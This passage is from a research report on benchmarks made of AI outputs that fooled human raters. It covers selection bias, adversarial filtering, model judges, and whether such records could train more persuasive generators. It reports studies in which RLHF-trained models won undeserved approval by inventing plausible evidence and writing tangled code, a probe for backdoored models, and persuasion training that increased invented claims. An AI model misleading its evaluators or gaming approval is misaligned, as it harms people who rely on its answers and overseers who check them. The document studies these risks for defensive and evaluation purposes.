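Most human-error filters select bad outputs for being convincing but don't apply that criterion to good outputs. A detector can therefore score above chance by labelling convincing outputs as bad, without checking whether they are correct.

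The example with 1,000 answers shows how this works. In the finished test, all 90 wrong answers and about 80 of the 90 correct ones look right to most raters. Now suppose a detector flags every answer that most people would accept:

| | Finished test | Source pool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 90 of 90 | 90 of 300 |
| Correct answers flagged | 80 of 90 | 620 of 700 |
| Overall accuracy | 56% | 17% |

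This detector does better than guessing on the test but would do worse than guessing in practice. It works on the test because the filter has reversed the relationship between human approval and correctness. In the pool, 87% of the answers most raters accepted were correct, compared with 28% of those most raters rejected. In the test, only 47% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with all ten of the rejected ones.

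The size of the advantage depends on what share of the good outputs people accept. If that share is c and the test has equal numbers of good and bad outputs, the shortcut scores 1 − c/2, so it has no advantage when people accept all the good outputs. For the two *SynCred-Bench* participants, c would be 0.88 and 0.56, so the shortcut would score 56% on a test filtered by the first and 72% on a test filtered by the second.

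Adding correct answers that people reject makes the problem worse. If the builder replaced the 90 random correct answers with the 80 that most raters had rejected, the majority would be wrong about every answer in the test, so a detector that always contradicted the majority would score 100%.

A detector can use the shortcut without human ratings by learning the cues that make an output convincing. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, fast speech was no more common in lies than in truthful answers. But if a builder kept only the lies that people believed and added truthful answers at random, fast speech would become a sign of lying. For assertive answers, filtering would exaggerate a real pattern. In the equal mixture described earlier, flagging every assertive answer would catch 66% of all factual errors but about four fifths of those that crowdworkers missed.

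The danger is greatest for detectors that developers train or adjust on a filtered set. There seems to be no published test of whether detectors use this shortcut on items selected by human error. The detectors that Yan and colleagues tested on Chameleon had trained on unfiltered images, so they could not have learned it.

The items in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* allow a similar shortcut based on length. In one version, GPT-4o padded the flawed answer to about twice its original length and left the correct answer unchanged. A judge that always preferred the shorter answer would do very well on that version. The benchmark limits this benefit by giving credit only when the judge also chooses correctly on the unpadded version.

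## How much depends on which people were fooled?

An item's misjudgement rate depends on the raters, their time and tools, and what they stand to gain by being right, so changing any of these can change which items the filter keeps.

Suppose a generator gives 100 wrong answers about medicines. Two large panels judge them, one of novices and one of pharmacists. For each panel, a filter keeps every answer that more than half the members accept.

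| Flaw in the answer | Wrong answers | Novices fooled | Pharmacists fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous combination of drugs | 30 | 70% | 10% |
| Dose far too high | 30 | 60% | 20% |
| Advice that used to be standard | 20 | 40% | 70% |
| Slip in a long calculation | 20 | 60% | 60% |

Pharmacists do badly on the outdated advice because they remember learning it, while many novices look it up. The novices' filter keeps 80 answers and the pharmacists' keeps 40, with only the 20 calculation slips in both sets. A detector that catches every bad dose and combination, half of the slips and none of the outdated advice would score 88% on the novices' set and 25% on the pharmacists'. Which score matters depends on who will read the generator's answers.

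### Time and pay

The best evidence on time limits comes from *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 50,444 people on a public website sorted pictures into real and AI-generated. After the first five pictures, the site randomly assigned each picture a display time. At one second, 43% of the AI images fooled most of their viewers. That share fell to 30% at five seconds, 25% at ten and 17% at twenty, and unlimited time lowered it no further. Selecting the images that fool most viewers would therefore keep two and a half times as many at one second as at twenty. These shares would be lower for ordinary AI images, because the researchers hand-picked convincing ones and left out those that more than 90% of viewers got right.

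The time limit also affects which flaws viewers miss. At one second, they did worst on images with functional flaws, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. They were right on 55% of these, compared with 59% of images with anatomical flaws and 60% of those with stylistic ones. With unlimited time, accuracy rose by 18 points for functional flaws and 11 for each of the others, which closed the gap. A filter based on quick glances would select more images with functional flaws than one based on careful inspection.

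Pavão let participants take as long as they liked, and they averaged 7.3 seconds per picture. Quick answers were close to guesses, and slower ones were more often right. The larger experiment, which randomized display times, shows that time itself helps. Pavão's result alone could mean only that careful people are slower.

Extra time helps readers less when they still can't reach the evidence. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people answered questions from a draft of QuALITY, whose own time-limited readers had 45 seconds. In a pilot, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, all too short to read a 5,000-word story.

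Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 per question and another $0.40 for each correct answer, to discourage guessing. They didn't vary the pay, so its effect is unknown. Raters in any such test also know that some items are bad. People scrolling through a news feed usually don't consider that, so real readers probably miss more bad items than raters do.

### Skill and experience

Experience with language models can matter even more than time. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine freelancers judged whether a person or an AI had written each article. GPT-4o had written half of the first 60 articles. The four freelancers who never or rarely used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were practically guessing. The five who often did caught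 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. The infrequent users were still confident, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

The experts judged 300 articles in total, including some that an AI had paraphrased or written to avoid detection, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. A filter based on that vote would have kept one of the 150 AI articles, so collecting 200 would take about 30,000 AI articles. A single novice would misjudge 200 AI articles out of fewer than 500, but mostly by chance, and the next novice would misjudge different ones. Nine people is a small sample, and the articles came from 2024 models, so these percentages may not hold for current AI writing.

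The selection of items can depend heavily on a single rater. One expert caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only 17% of those by the newer o1-pro and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI. The expert had taken contractions and slang as evidence of a human author. The other four experts each caught at least 87% of the same 30 articles. A filter based on the first expert's judgments would therefore have kept all 30, while one based on the majority's would have kept none.

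Raters' natural ability also matters. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that people with exceptional face recognition skills were better than ordinary participants at spotting synthetic faces.

Still, different people are often fooled by the same images. Kamali and colleagues took 39 of their hand-picked images and generated 482 more from the same prompts without hand-picking them. The public found the hand-picked images harder to recognize as AI-made than 84% of the new ones, so a few researchers' sense of what looked real predicted fairly well what would fool thousands of strangers.

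One could therefore ask informed people what would mislead others, instead of counting the people who were misled. Parrish and colleagues did both, because they needed one tempting wrong answer for each question. Wrong answers qualified because at least three of five hurried readers had chosen them, or because most readers who had finished the text named them as the most tempting wrong option. About half qualified both ways. New readers then had 90 seconds to choose between the right answer and the wrong one. Some saw only the text, some also saw quotations supporting each answer, and some saw written arguments as well.

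| Why the wrong answer qualified | Correct with text only | Correct with quotations | Correct with quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers named it | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The careful readers' picks misled new hurried readers more than did the answers that had already misled other hurried readers. Parrish and colleagues had expected the opposite, at least for readers with only the text, and could not fully explain the result. Luck may be part of the reason. If five people guess at random among four options, at least three will pick the same wrong one about 31% of the time, so some of the answers that hurried readers chose were probably not very tempting. But the differences are small, and answers in both groups should have been the most misleading but weren't.

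### When the adversary is a model

There seems to be no study that ran one filter with many different groups of people and compared the resulting sets. Researchers have done this with models as the adversary, mostly using a method called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of commonsense reasoning, introduced it to remove items whose answers a model can guess from superficial patterns. It works as follows:

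1. Train a language model on a small share of the items and set those items aside. Use the trained model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Split the remaining items at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on one part to predict the gold label from the numbers, and have it predict the labels in the other part. Do this for many random splits.
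3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right, counting only the classifiers that had not trained on the item.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number and only if they reach a set threshold. Go back to step 2 with the rest, and stop when few items reach the threshold or the set has shrunk to its target size.

If 40 classifiers predict an item's label and 36 are right, the item's score is 0.9. One minus the score is the adversary's misjudgement rate, so AFLite uses its classifiers much as a human-error filter uses a panel. But AFLite trains new classifiers in every round, and these can pick up patterns that the earlier ones missed.

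*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied adversarial filtering to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a strong language model at the time, dropped from 92.6% to 62.6%, and human accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 77.8%. When the filter used a much weaker model than RoBERTa as the adversary, RoBERTa's accuracy still dropped to 78.9%. Part of RoBERTa's drops may come from training, because Le Bras and colleagues also trained it on filtered items.

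Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, avoided that problem by filtering only the test items. They used 18 language models as adversaries, one at a time, on four datasets: SNLI, the similar MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set. These models are now out of date, but the results are mainly about how selection works.

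Stronger adversaries generally produced harder sets. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45% (chance is 33%). The commonsense tests also became harder, but most models still scored far above chance.

The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to the next. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters squeezed all the scores into a range of about 35% to 45%. A handful of items could then move a model several places, which made the test worse at showing which model is better.

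Models fell furthest in the ranking when they started from the same pretrained model as the adversary. They usually dropped several places, and they never rose. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote items to fool a particular model. RoBERTa was the adversary in ANLI's second and third rounds, and it scored well below chance on both.

Finally, the filter tended to keep disputed items. Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the stronger the adversary, the less those people agreed about the items it kept. The items that AFLite removed in its first round had consistently high agreement. Some of the disputed items may be difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, but Phang and colleagues could not tell how many were of each kind.

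### What should carry over to human adversaries

The adversary, meaning the group whose errors are used to select the items, should do especially badly on those items in other cases too, because the effect follows from selection. In the medicine example, pharmacists are wrong on 65% of the items chosen by their own errors and 26% of those chosen by the novices' errors, while novices are wrong on 64% of their own set and 50% of the pharmacists'. A detector trained on a group's verdicts resembles that group, so it should also do worse on that group's set.

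The preference for disputed items should carry over too, since human-error filters already tend to collect wrong labels, especially when the raters are accurate.

The drop to near-chance scores is less likely to recur when people select the items. The adversaries and the tested models in this experiment were the same kinds of language model, so they shared many weaknesses, whereas people and detectors often share fewer. For the same reason, a more skilled panel won't necessarily produce a set that is harder for detectors. The articles that fool expert readers of AI text might lack the telltale vocabulary but still be easy for a detector based on word statistics to catch.

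Selecting items with a human filter may or may not make detectors' rankings unstable. If people and detectors miss the same items, a strict filter could push detectors' scores closer together, as AFLite did. If they miss different items, the scores will stay spread out, but the order can still change when the filter alters the mix of failure types.

### Can a model stand in for the raters?

Human judgements are expensive (Russell and colleagues spent $4,900 on just over 1,700 of them), so test builders have a reason to ask a language model which items would fool people.

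In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar ability on exam questions whose difficulty for real students was known. They gave 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard it would be. They compared the models' difficulty rankings with the actual rankings for students, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medical questions to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The models' rankings were closer to one another than to the students', so polling several models may only increase confidence in their shared errors.

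Using models' own errors in place of human ones worked no better. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70.4% were answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. Telling a model to act like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging a model's difficulty estimates over several such roles did help, raising GPT-5's correlation to 0.47. Li and colleagues didn't train the models on students' actual mistakes, which might work better. Exam questions also differ from deceptive outputs, because a question can be hard without being misleading.

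In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge more directly. They used GPT-4o-mini to score AI-written news narratives by how believable an average reader would find them, and kept those it rated as highly believable and likely to be shared. Two people then chose the more trustworthy narrative in each of 200 pairs. The judge's scores predicted these choices with an AUC of 0.63.

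AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is roughly the chance that a narrative people preferred has a higher score than one they passed over. A perfect judge would have an AUC of 1 and a coin toss 0.5, so 0.63 is a real but weak signal.

Of the 300 wrong answers discussed earlier, 90 fooled most raters. Suppose a judge separates those 90 from the other 210 with an AUC of 0.63, and its scores follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups. If the builder uses the judge as a filter and keeps the 90 answers the judge rates most believable, about 38 of them would have fooled most raters. Picking 90 at random would give 27.

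Kanaan and colleagues' other checks point the same way. Both people agreed on a winner in 46 pairs where the judge had kept one narrative and rejected the other. They chose the kept narrative 29 times, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In a separate exercise, two people rated 180 narratives for trustworthiness. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with their average rating, while the two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with each other. A second person is thus a much better guide to the first than the judge is, although the two people didn't agree closely either.

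The judge also kept some styles of narrative more often than others, which would distort a test. It kept 90% of narratives written as third-person reports but only 45% of those that told the reader to do something, a form that many scams take. Believable narratives also need not contain errors. Kanaan and colleagues checked 150 narratives that the judge had kept and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none they could show to be false. A newer model might judge better than GPT-4o-mini, but the exam results suggest that general ability alone won't guarantee it.

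Models are also poor substitutes for expert raters. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written guide to the clues their experts used. It caught 78% of the AI articles overall, but only one of the 30 that o1-pro had written to avoid detection. The experts' majority vote caught all 30, so a filter using GPT-4o instead would have kept 29 articles that the vote would have removed.

### How filtered sets age

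People may stop being fooled by an answer that is still wrong. The filtered set then no longer shows which errors people miss, even if its gold labels are all correct.

Short practice has little effect. Parrish and colleagues' readers improved by about four points between their first and last ten questions, and Pavão's participants barely improved when they played again. Longer experience may help more. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study had no detection training and got no feedback on their answers, but they seem to have learned the signs of AI writing by using language models regularly. As more people use these models, text that fooled typical readers at first may look obviously artificial to them a few years later.

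AI help can change what people miss much faster, and it helps more with some errors than others. In the earlier example with 1,000 errors, a rater missed 140 fabricated facts and 180 fallacies, and those 320 errors became the filtered set. Suppose the rater then gets a search assistant that cuts the miss rate on fabricated facts from 20% to 5% and does nothing for fallacies. The rater now misses 35 fabricated facts and 180 fallacies. Fabricated facts are now only 16% of the errors the rater misses, but they are still 44% of the filtered set.

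That can make the old scores misleading. Detector A caught 90% of fabricated facts and 50% of fallacies, and detector B the reverse. They look similar on the old set, at 67.5% and 72.5%, but A would catch 57% and B 83% of the errors that raters with the assistant still miss. Much of A's score on the old set comes from errors that these raters now catch without a detector.

New generators can also make people worse at recognizing AI output. The expert who caught 93% of one model's articles caught only 17% of another's because the writing had changed, not the expert's skill. Images may show the same trend. Kamali and colleagues' participants recognized 73% of hand-picked AI portraits from 2024 generators, while Pavão's participants recognized 52% of hand-picked pictures of people from the newer Midjourney v7. The two studies had different participants and chose their pictures differently, so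 the newer generator may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a test set filtered in 2024 would contain none of the newer pictures.

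## Can records of what fools people train a more persuasive generator?

Training on records of raters' verdicts can make a generator more persuasive, even if a model trained on the same records predicts the verdicts only slightly better than chance. It is less certain that a filtered test set would add much to the data developers already have. How much it adds depends partly on what the test's builder releases.

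The builder may publish the items alone, the items with the raters' verdicts, or a model that predicts those verdicts. The items alone are enough to train a generator to imitate them. The generator then picks up whatever the items have in common, including their topics and length as well as whatever made them convincing. If the set includes only items that fooled people, it also can't be used to compare them with similar items that didn't.

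Verdicts supply that contrast if they cover the whole source pool. In the earlier example, raters accepted the 300 wrong answers 300 times and rejected them 600 times, and a developer could train a reward model on all 900 verdicts. The filtered set keeps only 90 of those answers, with 210 acceptances and 60 rejections, and the rejections mostly reflect which rater happened to see the answer. A developer would learn much more from the full record, which includes the 210 wrong answers that the filter discarded.

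A ready-made predictor saves the developer from training one. Its simplest use is best-of-n selection, in which a generator produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one the predictor scores highest. This leaves the generator unchanged, but the developer can also train it by using the predictor as the reward model in RLHF.

### Profiles selected to look human

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed how effective a poor predictor can be. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read short personal profiles and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. The human profiles came from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on Guru. The researchers generated the AI profiles with versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that they had trained on profiles from the same sites.

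In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy didn't help, nor did telling others after each profile whether they were right. But participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance (0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Since they were hardly ever right for good reasons, they must have shared some misleading cues, such as mentions of family, which they took as a sign of a human author.

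Participants relied on shared cues, which made their verdicts somewhat predictable. The researchers trained two classifiers to predict whether a participant would take a profile for human. One used a short list of language features, and the other was a small version of GPT-2 that read the text directly. The first learned from 38,866 judgements of about 4,900 profiles. On profiles held back from training, the first classifier was correct 57.6% of the time and the second 58.1%. Always predicting "human" would have been correct about 54% of the time, because participants called 53.8% of profiles human.

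The researchers then generated many new profiles with the same models and kept the 20% that the classifiers rated most likely to pass as human. They drew 100 of these for each kind of site and showed them to new participants, mixed with ordinary AI profiles and real ones. Participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.6% of the unselected AI profiles and 51.7% of the real profiles. For the freelance profiles, where the researchers combined both classifiers, the figure was 71%.

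This experiment measured whether text seems human, which is different from whether a false statement seems true. Selection may also have made the profiles less informative. One selected freelance profile described its author as a mother of three and grandmother of two who loves to tell stories, which sounds human but gives little information about the work on offer. The generators are also very old, and people's ideas about AI writing have probably changed since. None of this affects the basic mechanism, which needs only a predictor that is right a little more often than chance.

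### Why a weak predictor is enough

Suppose each output has a true score, which is how convincing a rater finds it, and a predicted score. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is ρ. An output whose predicted score is z standard deviations above average will have a true score that is, on average, ρz standard deviations above average. If mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, the output with the highest predicted score out of n has an average predicted score of mₙ. The expected gain in the true score is therefore

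ρ × mₙ.

| Outputs to choose from (n) | Expected maximum (mₙ) | Gain if ρ = 0.2 | Gain if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 |

A predictor with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in how convincing raters find the outputs, so it would be nearly useless for predicting whether a particular output will fool a particular person. Yet picking the output it scores highest out of 16 raises convincingness by about 0.35 standard deviations on average. If raters accept half of a generator's ordinary outputs, they would accept about 64% of the selected ones. If they accept a third, as in the example with 300 wrong answers, they would accept about 47%.

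The same arithmetic closely matches the result of Jakesch and colleagues. When the two verdicts are about equally common, a predictor with correlation ρ is right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so an accuracy of 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain is 0.25 × 1.40 = 0.35 standard deviations, which would raise the share of profiles taken for human from 51.6% to about 65%. The measured share was 65.7%.

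The formula measures the gain in standard deviations of the generator's own outputs, so selection achieves little if the generator writes nearly the same thing every time. The correlation may also weaken among extreme outputs. With 1,000 outputs to choose from, the highest score may go to one that exploits a quirk of the predictor and wouldn't impress a person, so the bottom row of the table probably overstates the gain.

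More convincing outputs aren't necessarily more misleading, either. In the example with 1,000 answers, most raters accepted 620 of the 700 correct answers but only 90 of the 300 wrong ones. A developer who selected for predicted acceptance would get more correct answers, but the wrong ones would be more convincing. The effect on readers depends on which change is larger.

### Rewarding a generator for approval

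Wen and colleagues compared the two changes by training generators to win approval, then checking their correctness and their effect on people. For reading questions, they used a small Llama 2 model that chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY and argued for its choice. One version of the training used a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 human evaluations of such arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users say which of two models gave the better answer.

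The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, they saw that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 for actual correctness.

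Raters then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions for each task, without knowing which outputs were which. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each answer, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each program. The acceptance rates below cover questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
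|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The raters hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs afterward (558 seconds against 540). After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The coding model wrote tangled programs, so raters had to rely on their own few tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

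For comparison, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the generators for being correct. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than under the other rewards. The reading model's arguments became unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and raters often said they were unsure. The misleading outputs therefore came from what the researchers had rewarded, not from reinforcement learning by itself.

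Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the coding model's errors with a probe. Earlier researchers had used this kind of probe on a model trained to write flawed programs when given a certain trigger. It separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 where guessing gives 50. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues modified it to work better. One possible reason is that a model with a hidden trigger has some internal sign of when it is writing a flawed program, while a model that makes an ordinary mistake may have none for a probe to detect.

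### What the faults in that experiment change

The critique published by ICLR Blogposts found serious faults in the reading experiment. The reward models never received the story for each question, so they could not check an answer against it. The generator received only the beginning of the story, which the critics estimated was too little to determine the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. When the critics reran the original code, the generator learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and argue for it.

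The critics then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and had the generator reason before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't test the task-specific reward or repeat the human study. In the programming experiment, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had exceeded the generator's input limit, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

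This considerably weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. When a generator can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, answering correctly may be the easiest way to get a high reward.

The faults matter less for the question of misuse. Somebody who wanted a persuasive generator would choose a reward based on what people accept, regardless of whether it is true. Leaving out the story had much the same effect, and real people accepted wrong answers far more often after training than before. The programming result also suggests that a persuader may not need a record of verdicts, because the researchers needed only a simple rule based on watching how people check programs.

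### Training for political persuasion

The largest test of persuasion training, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured changes of opinion. Its experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for it.

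The researchers compared two ways of learning from earlier conversations. For imitation, they trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues. For selection, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, the generator wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

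Selection increased the open models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Imitation added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. These results suggest that a record of both successes and failures is much more useful than examples of success alone, although the imitation data set was also smaller.

For leading commercial models, selection added only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be because those models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This fits the best-of-n formula, in which the gain from selection is small when outputs vary little, even with a good predictor.

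Selection also made the open models slightly less accurate. The share of their claims that an AI fact-checker rated as accurate fell by 2.2 points, while imitation raised it by 4.9 points. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. The reward model favored replies that contained more factual claims, and those replies persuaded better. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. In this setting, training for persuasion reduced accuracy as a side effect of increasing the number of claims. Training on a record of wrong answers that people believed could reduce accuracy more, because every example in it is false.

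Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, came closest to measuring how much a published set of ratings helps train a more persuasive generator. They used Anthropic's public dataset of persuasive arguments, which records readers' agreement before and after reading each argument. They started with a small open model that they had trained on conspiracy websites. They first trained it to imitate the arguments, without using the ratings, and then trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to prefer the one that had shifted readers' agreement more.

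The researchers tested each stage on 835 people, who read texts on ten political issues. Imitating the arguments increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the model trained only on conspiracy material. Training on the ratings of those arguments added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

With about 167 people in each group, however, the true benefit of the ratings could have been anywhere from zero to 0.2 standard deviations. The gain from imitation may also depend on the starting model, since one that has learned to write like a conspiracy website can improve a lot by training on ordinary arguments. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained could already hold a normal conversation, which may be why imitation helped them so little.

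Other recent work uses no human verdicts. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The juror was another language model, and the reward was the rise in the probability of guilt it reported. When the juror started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smallest model. Invented claims per case rose from about one to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when trying to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

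These results don't show that people would have believed the inventions. Misrepresenting the evidence was among the tactics most closely associated with a convinced juror, but the juror was a model, and the large Llama model's made-up information had not helped it persuade people. Researchers are also making simulated listeners more lifelike. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) rewards the persuader at every turn, using the simulated listener's internal probabilities. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models trained against varied simulated listeners changed beliefs more than those trained against perfectly rational ones. As simulated listeners become more like people, training a persuader depends less on records of real verdicts.

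### How much would a filtered test set add?

Someone who wants to train a persuasive generator but can't get a filtered test set can use other sources, many of them far larger. One is ordinary preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which such data bias the reward model, and then the generator, toward agreeing with users.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues roughly compares specialized verdicts with ordinary preferences. The reward model trained on evaluations of the same kind of argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by 24.1 points. The one trained on Chatbot Arena increased it by 23.5 points, although Arena users were comparing answers to their own questions and nobody had marked which of their preferences were mistakes. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the two training sets differed in size and neither reward model saw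 the story. Still, the results give no sign that training a persuader requires verdicts on exactly the same task.

A test set's small size also makes it hard to learn from. The cues that Jakesch and colleagues identified each changed the odds of a verdict by at most about 10%, or two to three percentage points when the odds are even. Suppose a filtered set has 200 items with three verdicts each, and half of the items contain a certain cue. The difference in acceptance rates between items with and without the cue would have a standard error of about four percentage points, which is too large to detect an effect of that size. With 38,866 verdicts, the standard error would be about half a point, but getting that many would take about 65 such sets, which would cover different tasks and raters.

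A persuader may also have a usable predictor already. GPT-4o-mini, with no training on human verdicts, scored the news narratives in the study by Kanaan and colleagues, and its scores had a correlation of 0.22 with people's ratings of trustworthiness. That is close to the 0.25 implied by the accuracy of the classifiers that Jakesch and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of judgements, though the tasks were different. The value of a new record to the persuader depends on how far it raises the correlation above what they could reach without it. If the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.30, the gain from choosing among 16 outputs would rise from 0.39 to 0.53 standard deviations. The persuader could get the same gain with the old predictor by choosing among about 75 outputs, which takes more computing but no new data.

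Leading models are also very persuasive without any such training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models, instructed to argue with facts and evidence, with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and in a later experiment they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. In the 2025 experiments, that instruction alone added 2.3 points over simply telling a model to be persuasive, as much as the reward model added for open models. Ordinary updates can have a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, and the more persuasive one made noticeably fewer accurate claims.

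The 2026 study also tested whether people can learn from such records. Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's opinion and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward they used more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. People and models learn differently, so this result is weak evidence about training models, but it does show that a detailed record of what worked is not automatically useful, even to experts with a strong incentive to use it.

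Records of what fools people could still add something to ordinary preference data. Preference data show which answers people like, but rarely which of those preferences are mistakes. A human-error filter identifies the mistakes by comparing people's verdicts with gold labels. A reward model trained on ordinary approval will often favor correct answers, as it did once the critics of Wen and colleagues had repaired the set-up. A reward model trained only on wrong answers, some of which people accepted and some of which they rejected, can't score well by favoring correct ones, so it has to learn what makes a wrong answer convincing. Someone could get part of the same effect by instructing a generator to defend wrong answers and then selecting for ordinary approval, but a labelled record would be more direct.

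Records of what fools specialized raters also call for caution. Millions of people have compared chatbot answers, but there are few public records of which errors get past pharmacists, auditors or the reviewers of security-critical code. Even a small record could be informative there, because anyone training a persuasive generator has little other data to use. Much of this information is already public for software, though not for most other professions. Anyone can trace repaired software bugs back to the changes that reviewers approved, as Yang, He and colleagues did.

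A model that predicts the verdicts is a greater concern than the test set. If the builder trained it on the whole source pool, it has learned much of what the discarded items could teach, and a persuader could use it for best-of-n selection immediately. The calculation about cues also assumes that the persuader starts with no information about what convinces people. A current language model has already learned a great deal about this, and it might infer the weaknesses of a particular group of raters from a few dozen well-chosen examples. That would make a small filtered set more useful to a persuader than one would expect from its size, and a restricted release easier to justify.

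No published study seems to have trained the same generator with and without a filtered test set and compared how often people accept its wrong answers. The nearest evidence is the null result for ratings in the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, but that study used arguments about political opinions, which have no gold label. Its data also included arguments that failed to persuade anyone, which a filtered set leaves out.

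## How can builders limit these biases and the risk of misuse?

The remedy that takes the least work is to keep a random sample of the items that the filter would otherwise discard. Raters have already judged the whole source pool, so the sample requires only some extra label checks and detector runs. With it, builders can estimate a detector's score on the whole pool as well as on the items that fool people.

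### A random sample and weights

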